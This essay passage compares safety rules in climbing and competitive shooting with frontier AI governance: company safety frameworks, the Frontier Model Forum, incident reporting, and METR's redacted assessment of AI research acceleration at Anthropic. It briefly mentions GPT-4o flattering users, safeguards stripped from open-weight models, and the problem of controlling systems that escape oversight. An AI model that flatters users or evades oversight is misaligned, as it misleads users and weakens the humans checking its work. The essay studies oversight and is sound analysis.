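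Traditional climbers protect themselves with removable devices, such as metal wedges, that they fit into cracks. Sport climbers rely on bolts, which let them climb blank rock and fall with less danger. To a traditional climber, a bolt beside a usable crack scars the rock and removes part of the challenge. The two groups cannot both have what they want on the same route, and anyone with the right tools can add or remove bolts. *US Bolt Chopper Banned By Judge From Chopping Bolts* describes an early case in Yosemite, where Royal Robbins cut the bolts from the first few sections of a route that Warren Harding had made.

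A dispute on Pikes Peak in Colorado shows how little a majority can do. Phil Wortmann, a teacher who had climbed there since 1998, put up new routes and wrote a guidebook to the mountain. In 2020, two other respected local climbers, Bosier Parsons and Brad Saren, began cutting out his bolts. They said he had broken a local tradition against guidebooks and against bolts where removable gear would do. Wortmann said he drilled only where he had to, and that he did it "because I don't want friends dying" (*Pikes Peak's 'bolt war' remains unresolved*, The Denver Gazette, 2021).

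The local climbers' association surveyed climbers, and 95 per cent of those who replied supported fixed anchors where removable gear was unsafe. Its board voted to replace the missing bolts, and it had already asked climbers to get a committee's permission before drilling new ones. Parsons was a former president of the association. The Durango Herald's *Pikes Peak ‘bolt war’ pits iconic climbers against each other* reported that cutting bolts was not illegal and that Saren responded to the vote with "Ouch, too bad." The Forest Service, which manages much of the land, said it typically did not intervene in private disputes.

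Some of these fights end. Colorado's earlier bolt wars died down after climbers came to accept heavy bolting in places such as Rifle Mountain Park and little of it in others, such as the Black Canyon of the Gunnison. Dividing the territory worked because a climber who disliked one area's customs could go to another. A dispute in western Massachusetts ended in court, where the climber Ken Nichols accepted a plea deal that included two years' probation, a ban from five cliffs and a promise never to cut another bolt anywhere.

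Land managers can settle the question on public land but have been slow to do so. The Forest Service oversees about 30 per cent of American climbing routes, and KUNC's *Colorado climbers say new rules proposed by feds would clarify use* (2026) reports that the agency never issued national guidance, so each forest made its own. In 2023 the Forest Service and the National Park Service proposed treating fixed anchors in protected wilderness as prohibited installations, as Outdoor Alliance's *Federal Agencies Release Improved Guidance for Wilderness Climbing* explains. Climbers protested, Congress passed a law on the subject, and the Park Service dropped its plan in December 2024, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Draft guidance issued in 2026 accepts the anchors as an appropriate use of wilderness but leaves decisions about particular places to local managers.

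Climbers' rules seem to spread when people agree on the goal and can test whether a rule serves it. Nobody wants a rope to snap, and a laboratory can measure when it will. Nobody wants to fall off the end of a rope either, but only the climbers can check that they have tied a knot there, so that rule is widely advised but less reliably followed. In the bolting dispute, climbers disagree about the goal, and more accident data would not settle it because some of them regard risk as part of what makes a climb worthwhile.

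### School marksmanship after 2004

Whoever controls entry to organised shooting can change everyone's rules at once. The Civilian Marksmanship Program (CMP), created by a 1996 federal law, runs competitions and trains young shooters across the United States. Some of them belong to the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps (JROTC), a military programme in high schools. In 2004, JROTC marksmanship programmes had four incidents that caused injuries, one of them fatal. The CMP and the military commands in charge then worked out which safety rules were most effective and taught them to the cadets.

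Gary Anderson (2023), in *Gun Safety on Target Shooting Ranges*, a former director of the CMP, describes the rules it now teaches. Each concerns a part of the gun:

- Muzzle: always point it in a safe direction.
- Action, the mechanism that loads and fires the gun: keep it open and unloaded, with a safety flag inserted, until a range officer allows otherwise.
- Trigger: keep fingers off it until the range officer has authorised firing and the shooter is aiming.

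The rules overlap on purpose. A shooter who forgets that a gun is loaded will probably not fire it if they keep their finger off the trigger, and if it does fire, the bullet should go somewhere harmless.

A safety flag is a brightly coloured marker that shows from a distance that a gun is empty. The first versions, about 20 years before Anderson wrote, showed only that the action was open. Designers then added a probe that reached into the chamber, but in air guns the probe could push a pellet further down the barrel. A group of coaches solved this by running a length of garden-trimmer cord through the whole barrel. The flags became standard in CMP competitions, and the International Shooting Sport Federation required them worldwide from 2013. They came into use at about the same time as the 2004 accidents, but Anderson does not say that the accidents led to them.

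The CMP also rejected some experts' proposal that shooters be required to switch on a gun's safety catch before anyone could treat the gun as unloaded. It did so because not all guns have a safety catch, and because it wanted shooters to concentrate on emptying the gun.

Anderson reports that JROTC programmes have had no injuries from unsafe gun handling since 2004. If such accidents happened at random once every six years on average, the chance of none in the 18 years from 2005 to 2022 would be about 5 per cent, so the record, if complete, is unlikely to be luck. But the record comes from the organiser, and Anderson writes that any incident could reinforce the public's false belief that target shooting is dangerous, so organisers have a reason to want a clean count. The count also excludes injuries with other causes. Anderson makes a similar claim about the CMP's National Matches, where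 he does not count a few people hurt by exploding guns or while working the targets.

The improvement is also partly due to authority that climbers lack. JROTC instructors work inside a military programme, and a student who ignores the rules can't simply move to the next lane. The American Alpine Club identified an equally simple remedy for accidents that happen while a climber is being lowered, but could only recommend it.

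### Frameworks that AI companies write for themselves

A frontier AI developer that writes its own safety framework also judges whether a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds. Anthropic's policy has let the company's board decide on revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. At OpenAI, a group of safety staff advises the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. These arrangements may restrain a hasty executive, but they give rivals, customers and the public no vote, whereas UIAA's delegates can stop a standard that suits only the manufacturers.

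OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the "High" level in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before releasing the model. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

The companies do not have to agree on which dangers to cover. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Either choice may be defensible, but neither company had to justify its choice to the other before a vote.

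Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

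There is a reasonable case for this provision, because withholding dangerous help from one model prevents less harm if anyone can already get it from another. But a second source reaches more people and is another system to misuse, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. The irrigators Ostrom studied kept their promises to follow the rules as long as most others did, whereas one careless competitor would be enough to trigger this provision.

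Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment in its original 2023 policy to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe, whatever other companies did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also wrote that its capability thresholds had proved harder to judge than expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that a company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk.

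Critics, including the organisers of a public statement in November 2026, have since held the change against Anthropic. Anthropic's main argument for it is that of the herder on Hardin's pasture, who gains little by holding back alone. The argument has some force, since a lone pause would not protect anyone from a competitor's model. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and a company that drops the promise because competitors are close behind has removed it for that very situation. It has also given those competitors one less reason to make the same promise.

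The companies made these changes because of new capabilities, difficult tests and competition, not because of a disaster like the one at Walchsee. Rules against the worst dangers, such as an engineered epidemic, have to be in place before the first disaster, so the companies need to learn from smaller failures and near misses.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the companies outside it

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to the UIAA's Safety Commission. Its members compare how they test for dangerous capabilities, and it publishes reports on good practice. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage counts the Forum's work among the potentially important efforts to set AI standards, which he defines as detailed, mutually agreed statements of what is "safe and secure enough". He argues that standards also need incentives to follow them and evidence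 that companies are doing so. A manufacturer of climbing equipment supplies a laboratory report as evidence, and its incentive is a label. The Forum has no label that companies can lose and no pass mark that models must reach.

It may be too early for AI companies to agree on what test result should stop a release, but they could first agree on how to run the test. Custer's commission likewise began measuring how ropes behave over an edge without knowing what result would be safe. A shared method would at least let outsiders compare one company's results with another's.

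The Forum's membership is also narrower than the commission's. All its members are AI companies, so it has no equivalent of the climbers' delegates. It is also closed to small developers, whereas a small rope maker can join the commission by getting one product certified.

Many developers remain outside the Forum, including Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Zhipu, another Chinese company, did sign the Seoul pledges, and in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. But these companies and the Forum's members have no common body that could turn what one group learns into a rule for both.

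DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Open release lets independent researchers study a model closely, but it makes some safety rules impossible to apply later. Via ferrata manufacturers could recall faulty sets, but a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Users can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

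Companies that refuse to join a voluntary safety scheme matter more in AI than in climbing. A climber who buys a rope with the UIAA label is safer whatever other people buy, so the label can protect climbers who look for it even if some manufacturers don't take part. Choosing a carefully tested AI model does not protect anyone from an epidemic that a stranger creates with a different model.

### Can AI incidents change the rules?

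AI companies sometimes learn publicly from their mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and approve of bad ideas. The company published an account of what its tests had missed and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. This is much like what happened after the lanyards broke, except that OpenAI's new rule applied only to OpenAI.

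The Forum's information-sharing agreement could spread lessons further, but only among its members. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a full account of how someone defeated a model's safeguards could help the next attacker, whereas a report about a short rope doesn't help anyone cause another fall. Software companies often fix a flaw first and publish the details later. AI developers could do the same for many incidents, although a fix doesn't help with open weights that people have already downloaded.

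Anonymity is harder to arrange for AI companies than for climbers. A climber among hundreds of thousands can describe a mistake without anyone guessing who made it. If the Forum published an anonymous account of a failure at one of six companies, competitors and journalists might soon work out which. Company lawyers also worry about what an admission could cost in court. Ferris noted that lawsuits were already increasing in climbing by 1990 and hoped the trend would not get out of hand. Brundage would combine fines for breaking safety standards with incentives to report mistakes honestly, and says AI governance still needs better ways to share incidents.

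California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days of discovering them. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year. This format protects the companies and may show whether incidents are becoming more common. But Williamson thought people did not learn from tables of totals like this, and an engineer at another company could read the summary without finding out which test to change.

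## Monitoring and what the monitors can see

Other people can learn from an incident only if somebody notices it and is willing to report it. In practical shooting, this is the job of a range officer, who stands close beside the competitor. People checking on an AI company are much further from the work, and a lot of what they would need to see happens inside the company before it releases a model.

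### A run under a range officer

USPSA shooters take turns on a stage, a set course of targets that each of them completes alone. One range officer carries the timer and stays with the shooter throughout, while a second records the score and watches from another angle. The officer with the timer controls the run through a fixed set of commands:

1. At "Make ready", the shooter faces the targets, loads the pistol and holsters it.
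2. The officer asks "Are you ready?" and says "Standby". A few seconds later the timer beeps.
3. The shooter draws, fires and moves through the stage, and the officer watches the gun rather than the targets. The muzzle must never point behind an imaginary line that runs through the shooter, parallel to the backstop. Shooters call this line the 180. The trigger finger must stay outside the trigger guard while the shooter moves or reloads. An officer who sees a breach shouts "Stop", and the shooter has to stop at once.
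4. At "If you are finished, unload and show clear", the shooter removes the magazine and holds the action open, and the officer looks into the chamber.
5. At "If clear, hammer down, holster", the shooter closes the action, pulls the trigger with the gun pointed at the backstop, and holsters it. The officer then calls "Range is clear", and people can walk forward to score the targets.

If both of them overlooked a cartridge, the final trigger pull would fire it into the backstop, where it should hurt nobody.

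An officer can see a mistake and still let it happen. Bernard (2025), in *STOP! (Before the DQ)*, describes a local match where a shooter showed an empty chamber but left a loaded magazine in the pistol. Closing the action would have loaded a cartridge, and the trigger pull would have fired it. The officer had already started the next command when another official shouted for them to stop. The officer had seen the magazine but thought mentioning it would count as coaching. Bernard argues that preventing the shot was the officer's job because the rules require the officer to inspect the gun.

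### Breaches that nobody calls

The National Range Officers Institute, which trains USPSA's officials, openly acknowledges that many breaches go unpunished. In *Going to DQ* (DQ means disqualification), Imel (2022) recalls competing for almost eight years before a first disqualification, which Imel called personally. Imel also recalls earning one at the second match and several more after that, but no officer called them.

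Some breaches go unpenalised because nobody sees them, or because the person who does doesn't recognise them. Others go unpenalised because the officer decides to have a friendly word after the run instead. Imel calls this "club culture" and says the sport is trying hard to get rid of it. Shooters post match videos online in which officers ignore obvious violations. Some clubs let a shooter who has broken a safety rule carry on for no score, which the rules have never allowed in Imel's 20 years in the sport.

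The results show up at larger matches. A shooter handles magazines in the safety area, where the rules forbid it, and the officials send the shooter home. According to Imel, the shooter always replies with some version of "we do it at home all the time". The shooter loses the entry fee and travel costs, and may not come back. Imel also warns that a lawyer could use a club's videos against the club after an injury.

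These lapses may do little damage to deterrence. In the invented example of the shooter who weighs gains against penalties, officers caught 90 per cent of breaches. If they let half of those go with a warning, the expected penalty falls from 18 to 9. Adding the shooter's own risk of injury brings the total to 19, still well above the gain of 10. The lapses do more damage to habit. A shooter who has handled magazines in the safety area every month for years isn't weighing penalties, and will do it again at a national championship without noticing.

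Nobody has counted the breaches that officers let pass, so we can't tell whether officers let pass one breach in ten or one in two. The videos would be a reasonable place to start counting.

Officers have understandable reasons for holding back from disqualifying shooters. *DQs are hard for ROs too* (Humann, 2019) explains that an officer often needs a few seconds to work out what happened, while the shooter is still moving with a loaded gun. Many officers feel bad after disqualifying someone, and Humann finds it hardest with people one knows, which at a small club means nearly everyone. The institute's courses teach officers to disqualify a shooter only when they know, rather than think, that a violation occurred.

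This standard protects innocent shooters but lets some guilty ones off. As with the official who fined Ostrom's herders, deterrence depends on the gap between the chance of punishing a cheat and the chance of punishing someone honest, and requiring certainty lowers both chances. USPSA reduces the problem by separating the order to stop from the penalty. An officer can shout "Stop" on instinct. The range master, the senior official at the match, then reviews every disqualification, and if the officer was wrong, the shooter runs the stage again. A mistaken stop wastes only a few minutes, so officers don't have to be certain before they act to prevent an accident.

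Clear rules also make the officer's job easier. To enforce USPSA's ban on handling guns between turns, the officer only has to see a gun in a shooter's hand, not guess whether it was loaded or argue about whether anyone was in danger. The trend towards fixed rules has exceptions, though. Bernard notes that the rules used to require disqualification for switching to a back-up gun without permission, and now only allow it.

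SSUSA's *Range Officials* (2025), an article from USPSA's own magazine, describes the opposite failing. Decades ago, some officers counted each disqualification as a personal success. The article credits improvement since then to more objective rules, better in-person training, and a push for officials to compete as well as officiate. Almost all the officials at the national championships now shoot the match themselves. Shooters can appeal decisions, and the institute has a procedure for disciplining officials. As evidence of improvement, the article cites a fall in complaints. But complaints would also fall if officials made fewer calls, which is the problem that worries Imel.

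### Why members do the watching

Monitoring takes work from the person who does it, while everyone shares the benefit. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) examines which members of 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia monitor anyway.

One study of groups that manage forests used an experiment to measure how many people in each group were conditional cooperators, meaning people who contribute to a common effort if others do too. It used a survey to measure how much costly monitoring members did, then compared both measures with the condition of each group's forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had better forests, and monitoring was one of the main ways those members got others to cooperate.

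This fits Ostrom's account of the conditional promise, in which each member keeps the rules as long as most others do. Someone who has made such a promise needs to know whether the others are complying. Free riders and people who would comply regardless have little use for that information.

The study could not assign people to groups at random, so some of the effect may run the other way. Members of a group with a healthy forest might become more willing to cooperate because they have seen cooperation work. Rustagi's later *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* tried to account for how the groups had formed and for existing differences between them. It found that groups had the best forests when they had both formal rules and cooperative values, and that neither was enough alone. If the same holds for clubs and ranges, they would need both clear rules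 and officers willing to enforce them.

People who are willing to monitor each other also achieve more when monitoring takes little effort. In the Swiss village of Törbel, which Ostrom studied, households cut their shared timber together on an agreed date, piled it into roughly equal stacks and drew lots for them. Nobody could cut at any other time. Villagers could enforce this rule by noticing anyone felling a tree on the wrong day, and didn't have to count how many trees each household had taken over the year. USPSA's rule about guns in hands works the same way, because it forbids something everyone can see instead of something only the gun's owner knows.

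Monitors are also often people who would have been there anyway. Valencia's farmers watch the neighbour upstream because they are waiting for the water, and shooters watch each other while they wait for their turn. Amateur radio operators hear one another's breaches when they listen to the band. None of them has to travel to an inspection or ask permission to look.

### What outsiders can see of an AI company

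The conduct of a frontier AI developer varies a great deal in how visible it is:

| Conduct | Who can check it | What limits the check |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework or test results | Anyone | The company may not have done what the document describes |
| Behaviour of a released model | Users and independent researchers | They can start only after the release |
| Training of a new model | Staff, and any evaluators the company admits | Commercial secrecy |
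| Use of unreleased models inside the company | Staff, and any evaluators the company admits | Outsiders may not know that the model exists |
| Protection of model weights | Staff and invited auditors | Publishing the details could help a thief |

The first two rows are the easiest to turn into rules that outsiders can enforce. For example, OpenAI's provision for relaxing its safeguards depends on what a competitor releases, which OpenAI can see. It could not easily apply the same provision to what a competitor trains or uses internally.

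Technology could let monitors see some of what they now miss. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that existing legal thresholds count the computing power used to train a model and attach no duties to running it afterwards. The paper rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how companies and customers run models. Fifteen already rely on technology that major providers use commercially, but they remain effective only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. A developer may well log what its unreleased models do, but outsiders would depend on that developer to keep the log honestly and hand it over.

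Most outside monitoring now consists of reading what companies publish. The most careful example concerns eight commitments that companies made at the White House from 2023. The companies promised outside testing, information-sharing and protection of model weights. They also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. Fifteen companies signed first, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

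Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, they searched for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the others.

The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. By contrast, all sixteen published reports on what their models could do, which also help to advertise the models.

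A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company that guards its weights well would score zero if it kept quiet about it, and could score a point for publishing a policy it ignores. Companies that made no audio or images got points for the commitment to label them because they could not break it. Wang and colleagues accept these limits, but they also blame the pledges for including no way to check whether anyone was carrying them out.

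The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 for the rest. Membership may have helped, because the Forum publishes advice on good practice. But the members are also the companies most directly concerned with frontier models, and some of the commitments made little sense for the others.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgement. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

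All nine companies scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety, which concerns how they would prevent a catastrophe from systems they could no longer control. Anthropic, for instance, got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. The gap could mean that companies put more effort into what outsiders can see, or that controlling very capable systems is harder than publishing documents, and the grades cannot show which. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so companies with low grades may dismiss it as a critic.

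Reviewers can still catch important changes by reading documents. The index's reviewers noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the finding to a wider audience. The reviewers could spot the change because the companies had published both their old and new pledges. If a company had kept the pledge in its published policy but quietly ignored it during a training run, the reviewers would probably have had nothing to report.

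### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Monitors need access inside a company to see more than this. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to test each one, and so do the people who check its work.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and that the access was better than METR had expected. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not test the unreleased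 models itself and had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's results on many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4.

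METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but called this guess very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the result.

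An outsider who saw only the released models could have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that those models alone would fit a single jump, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much harder to believe. This is a good argument for giving evaluators access to unreleased models, even if one disputes the size of the estimate.

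Readers, however, cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

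Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the race that worries everyone involved. It is also convenient, since the same secrecy protects a commercial lead. Someone who sees only the redacted version can't tell how much each motive shaped the redactions.

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

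The public sentence was literally consistent with that number. But the estimate was so uncertain that "about 2" would have been fairer than "not yet 2", and METR said much the same. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed by the time of the November assessment.

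METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that readers could not have found from the published summary of the survey alone. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

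### Who chooses and pays the monitor

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says the companies have provided access and free model use. METR therefore relies on these companies for the access it needs to do this work, though not for fees.

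The company also chooses its evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. Signatories of the September 2026 White House accord also promised to use outside auditors or evaluators.

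Under the arrangement that Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees work in its offices with company laptops and access to internal tools. Syzov (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian-language report for InternetUA. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic had broader rights over the November assessment, which METR had begun in August, because it could redact any non-public information. The new terms may not let METR publish much more of the same kind of evidence, though, if the details that show how fast research is moving also show how Anthropic builds its models.

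A reliable check requires more than access. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face stresses that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. A second team could not repeat the November assessment from the published version.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to the company, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

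Friendship between monitors and the people they monitor is a serious concern, since range officers find it hardest to disqualify people they know. But METR published two critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, one after working with Anthropic's staff for eleven weeks, so these ties have not stopped it from criticizing the company. Money and recruitment could solve the shortage of evaluators.

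Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a harder problem to solve. The company compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. A shooter cannot choose a more lenient range officer either, and Valencia's ditch-riders answer to an official elected by all the farmers on the canal. Anthropic could switch next year to a more lenient evaluator. Even if it never does, an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its wording.

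Companies could give up some of this control without waiting for a law. A manufacturer that wants the UIAA label pays for its laboratory report, but the laboratory must be accredited and must follow a test that the manufacturer did not write alone. AI developers could also pay into a common fund and let a shared body assign evaluators and set the terms for redactions. No company could then pick its own monitor, but the monitors would still answer to the industry, in keeping with Ostrom's principle. In the communities Ostrom studied, however, the people who hired the guards would themselves go short of water or wood if the guards failed. AI companies would bear only part of the harm from a missed danger, and they have a common interest in keeping bad news about the industry quiet.

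## Graduated sanctions for those who break the rules

Catching a breach achieves little unless whoever committed it faces a penalty. Ostrom's fifth principle is that penalties should start small and grow with the offence. Practical shooting seems to contradict this, because competitors are sent home after one mistake. AI developers have agreed on hardly any penalties, whether graduated or severe from the start.

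### Why lasting communities began with small fines

Most fines at Castellón were a few pennies, which can hardly have deterred a farmer whose crop was dying. Ostrom argued in *Governing the Commons* that small fines were useful mainly as information. The thief learned that the guards had noticed, and the other farmers learned that thieves got caught. Farmers who had agreed to keep the rules as long as their neighbours did needed that reassurance. Ostrom warned that a heavy fine could make someone who had broken a rule in an emergency resentful and less willing to obey it again.

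Small penalties also leave room for mistakes by the people who make the rules. In one Japanese village that Ostrom described, a detective patrolling the closed commons found about thirty neighbours, some from leading families, cutting poles to support their vegetables. The headman had set the opening day too late, and without poles they might have lost the crop. The villagers upheld the rule but asked the offenders only for a donation to the village school.

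Expelling people for a first offence can also drive out honest members. Suppose that guards have a 2 per cent chance each year of catching an honest member in an apparent breach, through a slip or a guard's error, and a 50 per cent chance of catching a habitual cheat. If the group expels people after one offence, it will lose a third of its honest members within 20 years. If it waits for three offences, it will lose fewer than one in a hundred, but the average cheat will last six years instead of two. Irrigators can put up with four more years of occasional theft, but a shooting club could hardly accept someone pointing loaded guns at people for that long.

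### One breach ends the match

USPSA's *Match Disqualification* rules allow no warning for a safety breach. Any competitor or official who commits one is out of the match.

Most grounds for disqualification are breaches of the muzzle and trigger-finger rules that officers watch for during a run. USPSA also disqualifies shooters who drop the gun during a run or put a finger inside the trigger guard while clearing a jam. A separate rule covers accidental shots, which include any shot that goes over the backstop, hits the ground within 10 feet of the shooter (unless the target is that close), or goes off while the shooter is loading or passing the gun from hand to hand. A shooter can be disqualified without hurting anyone, and in many of these cases nobody was in the line of fire.

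The rules also make exceptions. A shooter may briefly point a pistol at their own legs while drawing it, as long as their fingers are clearly outside the trigger guard. Someone who fires properly at a target is not to blame if the bullet flies off in an unsafe direction. Dropping an unloaded gun between runs breaks no rule, but a shooter who picks it up is disqualified, because a range officer must retrieve it and check that it is empty.

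The officer must write the reason for a disqualification, with the date and time, on the score sheet and tell the range master as soon as possible. Organisers may not delete the shooter's scores until the deadline for an appeal has passed, so the scores are still available if the shooter wins at arbitration. A shooter whose medical condition caused the breach must also stop for the rest of the match, but the rule treats this separately from an ordinary disqualification. This keeps the other people on the range just as safe without blaming a competitor for being ill.

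### What happens to repeat offenders

Disqualification is a harsh penalty but a short one, since a disqualified shooter can usually enter another match the next weekend. A breach in a shoot-off held after the main match doesn't affect the main match scores.

Some clubs add their own measures for shooters who keep getting disqualified. Imel (2023), in *Local DQ Policies*, says these typically apply after about three disqualifications in six months. The shooter may then have to take training, attend a range officer's course to learn the rules, or practise with an experienced local member. Some clubs temporarily bar repeat offenders from matches, and some increase the penalty with each disqualification. A range that also hosts archery or muzzle-loader events may count disqualifications from those events too.

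Clubs almost always wrote these policies after trouble with one particular person. Imel has seen shooters cause trouble because they had dementia, took medicines that affected their judgement, or tried to move as fast as an expert they had watched on YouTube. A range officer's course would do little for someone with dementia, so it makes sense for clubs to find out why a person keeps making mistakes before choosing a remedy.

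USPSA has no official policy on repeat offenders and no system for tracking them. A match director who turns someone away under a club policy must send headquarters a detailed report, but a shooter disqualified once at each of three clubs could look like a first offender at all of them. Imel tells members who want a national policy to ask their elected directors for it. Such a policy would probably help most where shooters travel between many clubs.

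The national rules do graduate the penalty for one offense. Some carbines can fire several shots with one pull of the trigger, but the sport forbids this during a match. A shooter who does it loses points the first time and faces disqualification if it happens again.

### When a fixed penalty works better

A fixed penalty suits a shooting match because the first breach might kill someone, so organisers can't wait for a second before imposing a serious penalty. The breaches are also fairly easy to define, and a shooter who is wrongly disqualified loses a day rather than a livelihood. If one breach led to a lifetime ban, officers who already hate disqualifying friends would probably do it even less.

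Disqualification also ends the danger, because the shooter has to pack the gun away. Harsh penalties can backfire when the offender is free to continue. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. If AI companies cut all ties with a developer after one missed safety test, that developer could keep training models and would have little to lose by skipping the next test.

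For AI, this suggests separating the order to stop from the punishment, as USPSA does. A company that had not finished a required test would hold back the model until the test was done, even for a first offence. Any further penalty could start small and depend on whether the company had made an honest mistake, reported it, or done the same thing before.

### What experiments show about punishment

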